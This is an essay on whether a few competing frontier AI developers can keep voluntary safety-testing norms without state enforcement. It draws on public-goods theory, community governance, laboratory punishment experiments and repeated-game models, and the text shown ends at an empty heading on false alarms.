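# Sustaining shared safety norms among a few competing firms without state enforcement

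## Shared safety testing as a public good among rivals

Frontier developers are the handful of firms that build artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for the same customers, researchers and money, but a serious accident with one firm's model could hurt people who never used it and turn customers and governments against all the other firms. Careful testing before release makes such an accident less likely, but it takes time and money, and a firm that skips it may reach the market first. Whether these firms can keep common safety rules when no law compels them to test is a new case of an old problem in economics and political theory, the supply of public goods.

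A public good benefits even people who did not help produce it, and one more person enjoying it does not reduce the benefit to others. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its members can exclude everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) gives a stable climate as an example of a public good, and satellite networks and academic journals as examples of club goods. Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit without helping to produce it. If everyone tries to free ride, nobody produces the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* notes that this is still a free rider problem, even though nobody is free riding because there is no good to enjoy.

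Safety norms or state enforcement might hold firms to their share. A safety norm is a rule on testing, disclosure or restraint that firms expect one another to follow and criticise or penalise one another for breaking. State enforcement is compulsion by law, with penalties that a court or agency imposes.

Whether a good is public depends on the group. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the example of a parade, which is a public good for everyone who lives in the tall buildings along the route but a private good for people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. Similarly, a benefit can be open to all four firms in an industry but closed to a fifth.

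### Findings, restraint and reputation

People who call AI safety a public good often mean different things by it. Blomquist and colleagues compared several international statements and found that one set of signatories meant technical safety measures, another meant scientific knowledge, and others meant the capacity to govern. They separate the good that everyone wants, a world with a low risk of AI disasters, from the tools that help to produce it. No one can shut a country or a firm out of the low risk, but many of the tools, such as computing power, research money and skilled people, are scarce and can be withheld.

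For a small industry, it is useful to distinguish three goods: test methods and findings, restraint in development and release, and the firms' shared reputation. They differ in who can be excluded and in how the firms' separate efforts combine. The usual assumption is that efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much of the good as its least active member provides, just as a sea wall protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, the group gets as much as its most active member provides, and the rest of the effort is wasted.

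Test methods and findings are a club good, at least for a while. A firm can patent them or keep them secret, and several firms can pool them and exclude others. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that AI researchers have long posted papers and code openly, so a safety technique tends to spread through the field eventually. A new method is close to a best-shot good, since one firm that works out a reliable way to verify a model's behaviour has done it for everybody who learns of it. A catalogue of known failures is closer to a summation good, because each firm's tests find different ones.

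The best-shot part is the worrying one because, if one good method is enough, each firm may as well wait for another to find it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argued in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that free riding should be greatest under a best-shot rule and least under a weakest-link rule, and their experiments strongly supported this. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep some findings to themselves. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes a model safer also makes it, or its successors, more capable. A better understanding of a model's inner workings, for example, may do both. Incident-response procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful output are easier to share, because a rival learns little from them about building a stronger model.

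Restraint means holding back a release, or stopping a line of development, when tests fail. Its benefit reaches rivals, customers and strangers, and no one can be excluded from it. Whether it follows the weakest-link rule depends on how dangerous a single unrestrained firm is. Suppose each of four firms would have a 10 per cent chance of causing the common accident if it released an unsafe model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is about 34 per cent if none of them holds back and 10 per cent if three do. Each firm that holds back removes a sizeable part of the risk, so their efforts roughly add up. If each firm's chance is 90 per cent instead, an accident is nearly certain when none holds back and still 90 per cent likely when three do, so almost all of the benefit depends on the fourth.

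So the more dangerous the technology, the closer restraint comes to a weakest-link good. Harrison and Hirshleifer's results suggest this should be encouraging, since nobody can count on others to make up for a lapse. But it also makes the arrangement fragile. *All It Takes Is One* (2021), an experimental study, compared a rule that added up players' contributions with a weakest-link rule when players did not know the threshold they had to reach. That uncertainty did not affect contributions under the additive rule, but it was particularly damaging to success under the weakest-link rule. Non-binding pledges improved the chances of success under both rules, and more so under weakest link. Developers who cannot say how much caution is enough are much like the weakest-link players who did not know the threshold.

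Commercial rivalry is a further complication. Olson contrasted firms lobbying for a tariff with the same firms trying to raise their price by cutting output. The lobby benefits from every new member, and a firm that stays out takes nothing away from the others. The price agreement usually needs every firm, because one that stays out can expand its sales until it has captured the whole gain. Each firm can therefore hold out for better terms. Restraint in releasing AI models shares features of both cases. Everyone can benefit from the added safety without leaving less for others, but customers whom a cautious firm keeps waiting can buy from an incautious one. It would therefore be rash to assume that the hopeful weakest-link findings apply unchanged to companies that compete for customers.

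An industry's reputation is also a public good for the firms in it, though it is of little use to anyone else. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear power companies created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) uses the case to illustrate how one failure can damage trust in a whole industry. Careful companies cannot avoid that damage, and if the public mainly remembers a single disaster, the industry's reputation depends on its least careful company. How far this holds for AI is uncertain. The paper does not measure the effect, and if customers can tell the firms apart, an accident at one may send business to the others, in which case a firm that expects to gain has no shared reputation to protect.

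### Four firms and one round of testing

In a simple example, four firms each decide once, without knowing what the others will do, whether to spend 10 on testing. Each firm's testing is worth 4 to every firm, including itself. These benefits add up, so if three firms test, all four receive 12, but only the three that tested have spent 10.

| Other firms that test | Payoff from testing | Payoff from abstaining |
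|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | −6 | 0 |

If all four firms test, each ends up with 6. If none do, each gets 0. A firm that skips testing while the other three test gets 12, and a firm that tests alone loses 6.

In every row, a firm gets 6 more by abstaining (right column) than by testing (middle column), because a firm that tests spends 10 and gets back only 4. The other 12 units of value it creates go to its rivals. Abstaining is therefore each firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, but if all four firms abstain, each gets 0 instead of the 6 it would get if they all tested. Game theorists call this a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in such a dilemma each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do, everyone prefers universal cooperation to none, and each player's best outcome is to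 be the only one who does not cooperate.

A manager at one of the firms might object that if she abstains the others will do so too. In a single round they cannot, because they choose before they learn what she did. (Firms that meet again and again can respond, which changes the problem a good deal.)

The figures also depend on the benefits of each firm's testing adding up. Suppose instead that testing follows a weakest-link rule, so that it is worth 16 to each firm if all four test and nothing if even one does not. Universal testing still pays each firm 6, but a lone abstainer now gets 0 instead of 12, so a firm that expects the others to test does best to test as well. The difficulty is now trust. Testing is worth its cost of 10 only if the chance that all three rivals test is above 62.5 per cent, which means being about 86 per cent sure of each if they decide independently. Askell, Brundage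 and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, list confidence in the others as one of five things that make cooperation on safety more likely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The other four concern payoffs: more to gain from joint caution, less to lose by being cautious alone, less to win by cheating, and more to fear if everybody cheats. In the original example, confidence alone has no effect, because a firm has the same reason to abstain whether it is certain its rivals will test or certain they won't.

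In the example, firms contribute resources to testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such contributions from cases where each party must limit what it does, as with pollution. Restraint in releasing models is a case of the second kind. The arithmetic still holds if the 10 is read as profit forgone through delay, but a firm that releases early may also take customers from those that wait. That would increase both the lone abstainer's 12 and the lone tester's loss.

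### Why small groups do better

A group of four has the advantage of being small, which the philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each can see that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

Olson turned this into a condition. Let V be what the good is worth to the whole group, C what it costs, and F the fraction of V that goes to one member. That member gains by paying for the good alone if F × V is greater than C, or equivalently if F is greater than C/V. In a group of thousands, F is tiny and the condition almost never holds, but it may hold in a small group. It fails in the running example, where one firm's testing is worth 16 to the group and costs 10. A firm would need a share of more than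 62.5 per cent, and each has 25 per cent.

Unequal size can change that. If one of the four firms is much larger than the others, it may have so much business at risk that each firm's testing is worth 11 to it, but still only 4 to each of the small firms. The large firm then gains 1 by testing even if no other firm does, so it tests without any agreement or penalty.

The large firm nets only 1, while each small firm gets 4 for nothing. Olson called this a tendency for the great to suffer "exploitation" by the small, and apologised for the word's moral overtones. The group also gets too little testing. Each small firm's testing would be worth 23 to the four firms together, more than twice its cost, but the small firm abstains because it would receive only 4 of that. Olson found that even the smallest groups usually provide less of a shared good than would serve them best, unless each member's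 share of any extra cost matches its share of the extra benefit. The large firm could fix this by paying each small firm a little over 6 to test, which would leave all of them better off, but it would need to be able to check that they had tested. Threatening to stop its own testing would not help. Carrying out the threat would leave the large firm 1 worse off, so the small firms have reason to doubt it, and even a small firm that believed it would rather lose the 4 than test at a net cost of 6.

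Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's term "privileged" to powerful states that might supply AI safety for their own reasons and benefit everyone else as a result. They add that states acting separately may provoke one another into racing. The same doubt applies to a leading firm, which has the most to lose from an accident but also has a close competitor trying to catch it.

The original example, with four equal firms, falls into a middle range. No firm gains by paying for everything, but each firm's conduct makes a visible difference, since one that stops testing costs every other firm 4. If the good is already there and one member stops paying, the others may stop too, and a member who foresees this may go on paying. "He might; or he might not," Olson wrote, and he thought that theory at his level of abstraction could not settle it. The middle range differs from the large group, where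 he was sure that voluntary provision fails, because its members notice what any one of them does. Whether they notice depends mostly on the group's size, but he observed that a group can also arrange to publicise who contributes. This matters a lot for firms that test in private, because four firms that can't see one another's work may behave like a much larger group.

### What customers and courts already pay for

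All of this assumes that a firm's only reward for testing is the 4, which would be odd in most industries. People would not pay much for a car without working brakes, as OpenAI remarks, and carmakers fit brakes without needing a pact with their rivals. Askell and colleagues set out the general argument. If customers can judge how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or buy something else. Accidents also damage a firm's reputation, and injured people sue. A firm that expects to be in business for a long time therefore has plenty of its own reasons to be careful. In the example, any private return of more than 6 on top of the 4 makes testing the best choice whatever the others do, which removes the dilemma.

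This reply is right about many product-safety problems, and it probably covers a fair part of AI testing too, because a business customer will soon notice a model that gives wrong answers or breaks down. But it supports relying on markets alone less than it may appear to. Drug companies also profit from speed, and Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces together have raised the minimum standard. Some of that pressure comes from state enforcement, which is absent here.

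They also give several reasons why the ordinary rewards may fall short for AI. Customers cannot inspect a complex model, and the developer itself may not understand it well enough to know how risky it is. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor way to learn about irreversible harms. Many of the people who would suffer are not customers, so their losses don't show up in the firm's sales. And a court cannot collect more than a firm has. If a firm worth 5 billion dollars has a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing 500 billion dollars of damage, the expected harm is 500 million dollars, but the firm can expect to pay at most 5 million. A test that costs 50 million and removes the danger would be well worth the money for society but not for the shareholders, even under a perfect liability law. Insurance may not solve this problem, because the loss may be too big for the insurer as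 well.

The shortfall matters more when a firm gains more by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse a pessimistic case, in which the first firm to market has at least a moderate advantage and companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this of real companies. In some industries latecomers do better, because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. In those industries, a few months of extra testing do a firm little harm, and the 10 in the example is too high. The dilemma is sharpest when a short delay can lose a firm its lead and the tests are ones that customers never see, for rare accidents that would mostly harm other people.

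## State, market and community as ways to provide it

Customers rarely pay for safety tests they never see, which guard against accidents that would mostly harm other people. Economists used to look to the state to fill such gaps in what markets supply. In *Social Capital and Community Governance*, Bowles and Gintis (2001) thought the choice between market and state too narrow and argued for a third mechanism, the community. They define a community as a group of people who deal with one another directly, often and in several ways. Members need not like each other, and they usually lose something by leaving. Workmates, neighbours, business networks and street gangs can all qualify.

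### What each mechanism is good for

A market uses what each buyer and seller privately knows, and people take part in it for gain. It works best when the parties can cheaply write and enforce a contract that covers everything that matters to them. It also helps if whoever makes the decisions keeps the profit and bears the loss, because competition then drives out the inept. If the contract omits something important, the seller can skimp on it. A customer could require a developer to run a named test on a model, but a requirement to look hard for failures the developer would rather not find would be much harder to write. Strangers whom the model might hurt have no contract with the developer.

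Only the state can make rules and compel everyone to follow them. Bowles and Gintis think this power suits tasks that succeed only if everybody takes part, such as social insurance or paying for national defence. Officials work from what they can find out and prove, and the fear of a penalty gives people a reason to comply. The state fails where officials know too little or don't answer to the people they govern. For example, an outside inspector may not know which test results to ask a developer for.

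In community governance, the members of a small group uphold its norms by watching one another and rewarding or penalising what they see. They rely on knowledge of each other that a judge or an official could not easily get. They act out of a mixture of trust, pride, and the wish for respect and revenge. A penalty may be as slight as a raised eyebrow or some gossip, which hurts more when it comes from someone you have to work with.

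Bowles and Gintis give the example of seven shrimp boats in Toyama Bay, Japan, whose crews share income and costs, mend their nets together and tell each other where the shrimp have gone. A skipper might be tempted to hide part of his catch, so the boats unload and sell at the same time, when everyone can see. The cooperative had lasted thirty-five years when Bowles and Gintis wrote about it. Tips about where the shrimp have moved would be hard to cover in a contract, and no fisheries inspector could tell whether a skipper had withheld a tip.

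Communities fail too. They have to stay fairly small, and members who prefer to deal with each other miss better deals with outsiders. People who choose their own groups can also end up in more uniform ones than any of them wanted. Worse, communities usually depend on separating insiders from outsiders, which Bowles and Gintis (2002) warn may be "morally repugnant and economically costly". A group that is good at enforcing norms will also enforce bad ones just as well. White residents of Ruyterwacht, near Cape Town, for example, worked together very effectively to resist racial integration. Similarly, a few rival firms might protect one another from newcomers or embarrassing disclosures in the name of safety.

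The political theorist Michael Taylor asked whether community could keep order with no state at all. *Anarchy and community* (Taylor, 1982) argues that social order is partly a public good, so people will not maintain it unprompted. Taylor therefore rejected the hope, common among anarchists, that the problem would disappear once society had improved human nature. *Epilogue* (Taylor, 1982), the last chapter of the same book, concludes that people can do without a state to the extent that they live as a community, which requires rough economic equality among them. But communities have to be small, so the same problem recurs between communities. Developers in one country who made a pact would have this problem with developers in another, whose managers they may seldom meet.

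A small group is not necessarily a community. *Introduction to ‘The Possibility of Cooperation’* (Taylor, 1987) describes how seventeen countries set up the International Whaling Commission after the Second World War to limit their catches. The Commission had no enforcement powers, and its members often rejected the quotas that biologists recommended or could agree only on higher ones. During the 1950s and 1960s, whalers brought the blue and fin-back whales close to extinction, knowing they were killing far more than the stocks could replace. Taylor was fairly certain that the blue whale survived only because hunting the few that remained had become less profitable.

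Singleton and Taylor (1992), in *Common Property, Collective Action and Community*, re-examined field cases that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had collected to explain why only some groups manage a shared resource by themselves. They argued that a group can do so to the degree that it resembles "a community of mutually vulnerable actors". Frontier developers are certainly vulnerable to one another's accidents, but it is much less clear whether they are vulnerable to one another's disapproval, which community governance also requires.

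### Why members might pay to punish

Bowles and Gintis's argument that communities can supply public goods has three premises:

1. Members who deal with one another today will probably do so again, so each has a reason to behave well now and avoid retaliation later.
2. Because they meet often, members can cheaply learn what the others are like and what they have been doing.
3. Some members will punish a free rider even when it costs them something and they don't expect to get it back.

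If all of this is true, a member considering free riding can expect the others to notice and to make sure it loses more than it gains.

Bowles and Gintis cite a study of Chicago neighbourhoods to support the point about lasting contact. Residents were less likely to speak sternly to children who skipped school or painted graffiti where people moved often and few owned their homes. Ethnic diversity mattered considerably less. Violent crime was markedly lower where neighbours were ready to step in, even after the researchers allowed for past crime rates. Some of this may run the other way, since stepping in takes less courage where streets are safe.

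The claim about costly punishment is the most contentious, because punishing a free rider is itself a public good. Taylor made this objection to theories in which norms solve the problem by themselves. Everyone in the group gains when a free rider starts complying, so everyone would prefer that someone else do the punishing. Suppose one of the four developers skips its tests. A rival that attacks it publicly risks a lawsuit or a lost partnership, while the other two benefit from any improvement without taking that risk. A theory that explains testing by punishment must therefore also explain why a firm would punish a rival.

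Bowles and Gintis argue that a considerable fraction of people are "strong reciprocators", who tend to cooperate with others and to punish those who don't, even when self-interest cannot justify it. Many economists had tried to explain cooperation through self-interest and repeated dealings alone. Bowles and Gintis found those explanations inadequate and turned to laboratory experiments for evidence.

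### Punishment in the laboratory

The experiments use a public goods game, which is close to the four firms' problem. Each player receives tokens worth money and decides how many to put into a common account. In the version relevant here, there are four players, and each token in the account pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who contributed it. This is the same ratio as in the testing example, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

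*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60 per cent of what players had. By the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 players gave nothing. When experimenters asked about the decline, cooperative players said they had become angry with people who gave less, and had cut their own contributions because they had no other way to retaliate.

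In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, players had 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. After each round, they saw what the others had given and could pay to penalise any of them. Each penalty point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round, and a player's first point against any one person cost 1 token.

If three players give all 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens instead of the 32 he would have earned by giving everything. If each of the others then buys one punishment point against him, he loses 30 per cent of his earnings and ends up with 30.8. The three spend 3 tokens in total to wipe out his gain of 12. But a selfish player would never buy a point in the last round, because there is no later behaviour to influence. If all the players are selfish and know that the others are too, they can reason backwards from the last round and will neither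 punish nor contribute in any round.

The players did not behave like this. Average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| Groups of four | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same members throughout | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Members reshuffled every round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Keeping the same members in a group did little for cooperation by itself. The experimenters hid which player had given what in earlier rounds, so nobody could build a personal reputation. Once players could punish each other, the stable groups got almost all the possible gains from cooperation, even in the last round.

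Stable groups may have done better for at least two reasons. Bowles and Gintis think people care more about free riding when it damages a group they belong to. Fehr and Gächter point out that people with a shared history can form a common standard of what each should give. In the last round, 82.5 per cent of players in the stable groups gave all 20 tokens. In the reshuffled groups the most common contribution was 15, and only 14 per cent of players chose it. If a common standard is what matters, AI developers have a harder task than the students did, because no amount of testing is as obvious a standard as giving all 20 tokens.

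The averages also hide some failures. Two of the ten stable groups ended well short of full cooperation, at 13.5 and 10.5 tokens. The public depends on a single group of firms in each industry, so a mechanism that works in eight groups out of ten is less reassuring than the average of 18.2 suggests. The laboratory also provided an exact record of everyone's contributions and a cheap penalty that always worked, both of which firms would have to create for themselves.

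Later work found that people also punish cooperators, which is a more serious problem. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in sixteen cities around the world. Players punished free riders to a fairly similar extent everywhere, but in some cities they were just as hard on people who had given at least as much as the punisher. Most earlier research on punishment had used participants from groups in which this was rare. Players gave less in cities where they punished cooperators more, and city averages ranged from 29 to 90 per cent of players' tokens.

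Revenge seems to be part of the reason. Players did not know who had punished them, but those who had lost more tokens in one round did more to punish generous players in the next. This makes some sense, since generous players were the most likely to have punished them. A developer criticised by a rival for careless testing would know who the critic was and could retaliate directly. The critic may well be one of the more careful firms, and the others might then keep quiet.

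A group's level of cooperation also depends on where it starts. Members who are willing to punish offenders carry a light burden when most others cooperate, because there are few offenders. When most members free ride, the burden is heavy and the punishers may give up. Bowles and Gintis conclude that two groups with the same mix of selfish and public-spirited members can settle at very different levels of cooperation, depending on their recent history.

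### Are a few firms a community?

Frontier developers easily fit part of Bowles and Gintis's definition of a community. There are few of them, and they expect to keep dealing with one another. They also interact in several ways, competing for customers and researchers and reading one another's papers. Bowles and Gintis count business networks as communities and mention the small firms of the "third Italy", which work together on marketing, research and training, with help from local governments, and so survive in competition with much larger companies.

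Firms are less willing to punish than individuals are. In the experiments, angry people spend their own money to punish others. A company does not feel anger or shame, and its managers may have to justify a costly quarrel with a rival to shareholders. On this view, firms will punish only when it is profitable, so the laboratory results are a poor guide to their behavior.

But people make a company's decisions, and chief executives can be proud, ashamed or resentful like anyone else. They are also spending mostly other people's money, so acting on a grudge may cost them less personally than it would cost a student with 20 tokens. That is not very reassuring, because the same executive may be just as ready to take revenge on a rival whose criticism was fair.

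Researchers are a better candidate for a community than the firms that employ them. Many of them know one another and change employers within the field. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. A researcher who moves knows roughly how carefully her last employer tested, even if a confidentiality agreement keeps her from giving details. Researchers can also penalize a careless firm by refusing to work for it. In the four-firm example, the threat of losing staff worth more than 6 to a firm would make it test. This can work even if the firm's managers feel no shame, as long as the people they want to hire would be ashamed to work there.

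But easy movement between firms can make disapproval less effective. Bowles and Gintis assume that people lose something by leaving a community, which is part of why other members' disapproval matters to them. A researcher whose colleagues think him reckless can take a job with people who don't mind. The most careful researchers may gather at one firm, leaving fewer people at the others to object. A researcher's closest community may also be her own firm. Colleagues there share long hours, secrets and often a stake in the company's success, and the norm they enforce on one another may be to beat the competition.

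The firms' interests are also further apart than those of most communities that Bowles and Gintis describe. The Toyama Bay crews pool their income, so a good catch for one boat is good for all seven. Developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster, but each also wants the others' customers. In experiments with two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperation falls sharply as the players' interests diverge. The developers are in contact with each other, as members of a community are, but they don't have much of a common stake. The case for relying on community is stronger among their researchers, provided that they agree on what counts as careless and can find out when it happens.

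### Why the three may work better together

Bowles and Gintis argue that under well-designed institutions, communities, markets and states are complements, so each works better when the others are present. Chicago residents had more success against crime because they could call the police. Japan's more than one thousand fishing cooperatives can add their own rules to national and prefectural regulations but cannot override them. Farmers who run their own irrigation systems have done better in Taiwan than in South India, and Bowles and Gintis partly credit Taiwan's government, which deals with cases that the farmers' informal penalties cannot handle.

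Experiments in sixteen cities fit this view. Herrmann and colleagues found that players punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people took civic duties less seriously. This is only a correlation, and strong law and good civic habits may share some other cause. But it is evidence against the idea that communities grow strong wherever the state is weak.

Developers who keep a safety norm without state enforcement still have courts for their contracts, police to deal with theft, and a legislature that might regulate them if they fail, so they are not living in Taylor's anarchy. By assumption, though, no law compels the testing itself. If the mechanisms are complements, the lack of such a law does damage in two ways. The state does not stop the worst offender, and no stronger penalty follows when an offender ignores the firms' own penalties.

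State intervention can also discourage cooperation. Bowles and Gintis cite considerable evidence that fines and similar appeals to self-interest may make people less willing to cooperate of their own accord, an effect economists call crowding out. The evidence covers work effort, compliance with norms and conservation of the environment. As the title of one study they cite, "A Fine is a Price", suggests, people who used to regard something as an obligation may start to regard it as something they can pay to avoid.

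Suppose a regulator fines a firm 3 for skipping tests when skipping them saves the firm 6. A firm that cares only about profit skips them with or without the fine. A firm that used to test because its staff thought it right may now skip the tests and pay the fine, which would reduce testing. A fine of 7 would make both firms test. Crowding out is therefore most dangerous when a penalty changes how people think about a duty but is too small to make them perform it.

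In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, by contrast, penalties made people contribute more. Bowles and Gintis think these penalties probably worked partly through shame. A fellow contributor who pays to impose a penalty shows disapproval, which an official schedule of charges may not convey. This would explain why the results differ, but their evidence for shame is indirect.

Crowding out is a serious worry for AI developers only if their managers and researchers already hold themselves to a norm, because a fine could then weaken their willingness to follow it. Anyone who thinks that firms care only about profit, and so cannot form a community, has little reason to worry about this.

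Formal rules may also weaken a community by giving its members less reason to deal with each other. Bowles and Gintis note that where people have relied on informal enforcement, more precise property rights may reduce the repeated and varied contact that community governance depends on. Something similar could happen with safety testing. If safety staff at rival developers regularly called each other about strange test results, a statute specifying exactly what each firm must report, and to which office, might lead them to file the required reports instead of calling.

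## Cooperation sustained by repeated dealing

Community governance relies partly on people who punish free riders even when they lose by it, and profit-seeking companies may have few such people in charge. But firms in a small industry expect to keep dealing with each other, and this can sustain a norm even if all of them are entirely selfish. Much of the theory comes from research on companies that collude to keep prices high and on environmental treaties between governments, because in both cases the parties usually have no court to enforce their agreement.

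### What a firm loses by skipping its tests

Suppose the four firms in the earlier example face the same choice in every round, with no known last round. Testing costs a firm 10 and gives each of the four firms, including itself, a benefit of 4. All four test in the first round and keep testing as long as no firm defects. If a firm defects, meaning that it skips its tests while the others do theirs, all four stop testing permanently. Game theorists call this plan a grim trigger.

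A firm that keeps testing earns 6 in every round. A firm that defects earns 12 in that round, because the other three are still testing, and 0 in every later round. The better choice depends on the firm's discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 6 in the next round is worth 5.4 now, and 6 in the round after that is worth 4.86. An endless series of 6s is worth 6/(1 − δ), so testing pays if

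6/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, or δ ≥ 0.5.

With n firms, a cost of c for each test and a benefit of b to every firm, the same steps give

δ ≥ (c − b)/((n − 1)b).

The top line is what a firm saves by skipping its own test, and the bottom line is what it gets from everyone else's.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) derives the same discount-factor threshold of 0.5 for two firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and also expresses it as an interest rate. A firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at a rate R per round has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R), so 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 per cent per round, and few healthy companies discount future profits that heavily.

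Every firm has to meet the condition, however, and some have less at stake than others. Suppose each test is worth only 3 to one of the four firms. That firm earns 2 a round when all four test and 9 in a round when it alone skips testing, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.78. If each test is worth 2.5 or less to the firm, it gains nothing from universal testing and will not keep testing, however patient it is.

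### Late discovery and a gain in the market

In the calculation so far, the other firms discover a defection immediately. But developers test in private, so there may be a detection lag between a defection and its discovery. If the others discover it only after T rounds, the defector collects 12 in each of those rounds. Testing is then worthwhile if δ is at least 0.5^(1/T), which is 0.84 for a lag of four rounds.

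This condition is easier to meet than it looks. It requires a firm to give payoffs at the time of discovery at least half the weight it gives to payoffs today. If a round lasts three months, a lag of four rounds is a year, and a firm that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year gives next year's payoffs a weight of 0.91. Only a lag of more than seven years would tempt that firm to break the norm.

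A defector may also win customers from rivals that are still testing. If these customers bring in another 6 in the round, the defector earns 18 instead of 12, and the one-round threshold rises to 0.67. If the lag is four rounds and the defector earns the extra 6 in each, the threshold rises to 0.90.

Cooperation is much harder to sustain if customers who switch to an early release don't switch back. Suppose the defector earns 18 in the first round and then, because some of those customers stay, 3 in every later round even though nobody tests any more. The threshold discount factor is now 0.8. If the customers who stay are worth 6 a round, the firm earns as much after the breakdown as it did before, so the threat of a breakdown won't deter it at any discount factor.

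### The effect of numbers

More firms usually make cooperation harder, but how much harder depends on how much a firm can gain by defecting. Suppose each test is worth 16 in total, split equally among the firms. If every firm tests, each earns 6, regardless of how many firms there are. A lone defector earns 8 in an industry of two firms, 12 with four and 14 with eight. The table compares the discount factors needed to sustain testing with those needed for price collusion, calculated using Ivaldi and colleagues' formula, 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms.

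| Number of firms | Testing | Price collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

In price collusion, a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market, so it gains more the smaller its share was. The threshold therefore approaches 1 as the number of firms grows. For testing, it levels off at 0.625, because skipping a test saves a firm at most the 10 that the test costs. Frontier developers are probably somewhere in between, since skipping tests both saves money and wins customers. If a test is worth 4 to each firm however many firms there are, as it might be when it protects the whole industry from a scandal, adding firms makes cooperation easier, and the threshold for eight firms is only 0.21.

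In theory, then, a thousand reasonably patient firms could keep a testing norm. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, notes that such results conflict with Olson's view that only small groups can do this. Part of the explanation is that members of a large group don't notice one another's lapses. Barrett found a second explanation, which concerns whether anyone would carry out the threat to punish a lapse.

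### If one firm might win outright

The threat to stop testing works only if the firms expect to keep dealing with each other. If they knew which round would be the last, they could reason backwards from it, like selfish players in Fehr and Gächter's ten-round game, and none of them would ever test.

A possible end has a similar but milder effect. Suppose that in each round there is some chance that one firm pulls so far ahead that it no longer needs the others and they can no longer hurt it. A firm's effective discount factor is then its usual discount factor multiplied by the chance that this does not happen. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 is well above the threshold of 0.84 for a four-round lag. But if it believes there is a 15 per cent chance in every round that somebody wins outright, its effective discount factor is 0.81, and it will defect even if skipping tests does not improve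 its own chance of winning. If skipping tests does improve that chance, the temptation is greater.

Ivaldi and colleagues similarly argue that firms have less to lose from retaliation if they expect new entrants to reduce their profits anyway, while the immediate gain from cheating stays the same.

Whether AI development has a finishing line is uncertain. Askell and colleagues call the argument that it does speculative, and think developers may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would give them the long future that cooperation needs. But they also cite work suggesting that perpetual races tend to end with one entrenched leader. Whether firms cooperate in a repeated game depends on what they believe about the future, even if they're wrong, so an executive who is convinced that the next two years will settle everything will act on that belief.

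### What the folk theorem proves

The grim trigger is one example of a more general result called the folk theorem. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own plan. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for every feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure by itself. In the example, each firm can secure 0 by never testing and gets 6 if every firm tests, so universal testing can be an equilibrium outcome if the firms are patient enough.

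Many worse arrangements are also equilibria. All four firms can test only every other round if the discount factor δ is at least 0.71. Three firms can test in every round while the fourth never does, earning 2 each while it earns 12, if δ is at least 0.75 and the alternative is that everyone stops testing. Nobody ever testing is an equilibrium at any discount factor, because a firm that expects the others not to test loses 6 by testing.

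Barrett complains that the theory lacks "cutting power" because single-round models cannot explain why countries ever cooperate, and models with endless repetition cannot explain why they sometimes don't. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about industries, that theory identifies the possible equilibria but does not predict which one will emerge. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, found the same problem in a model of two AI developers, where racing and holding back to a safe pace are both equilibria at middling levels of risk.

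The theorem does show that a norm need not fail just because firms are selfish. Repeated dealing also makes a firm's choice depend on its trust in the others, which had no effect in a single round. Suppose a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 thinks that its three rivals will either all follow the grim trigger or all never test. If they follow the trigger, testing is worth 60 to it and defecting is worth 12. If they never test, it loses 6 by testing in the first round and then stops. It should therefore start by testing if it puts the chance of the trigger at 11 per cent or more. Less patient firms need more trust to start, and with a discount factor of 0.6 the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

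Public pledges and meetings between executives can be useful even when nobody can enforce what they agree. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) suggests that international talks can be seen as a way to coordinate on a good equilibrium. A firm's pledge can do this only if the other firms believe it and keeping it is already in the firm's own interest.

### False alarms

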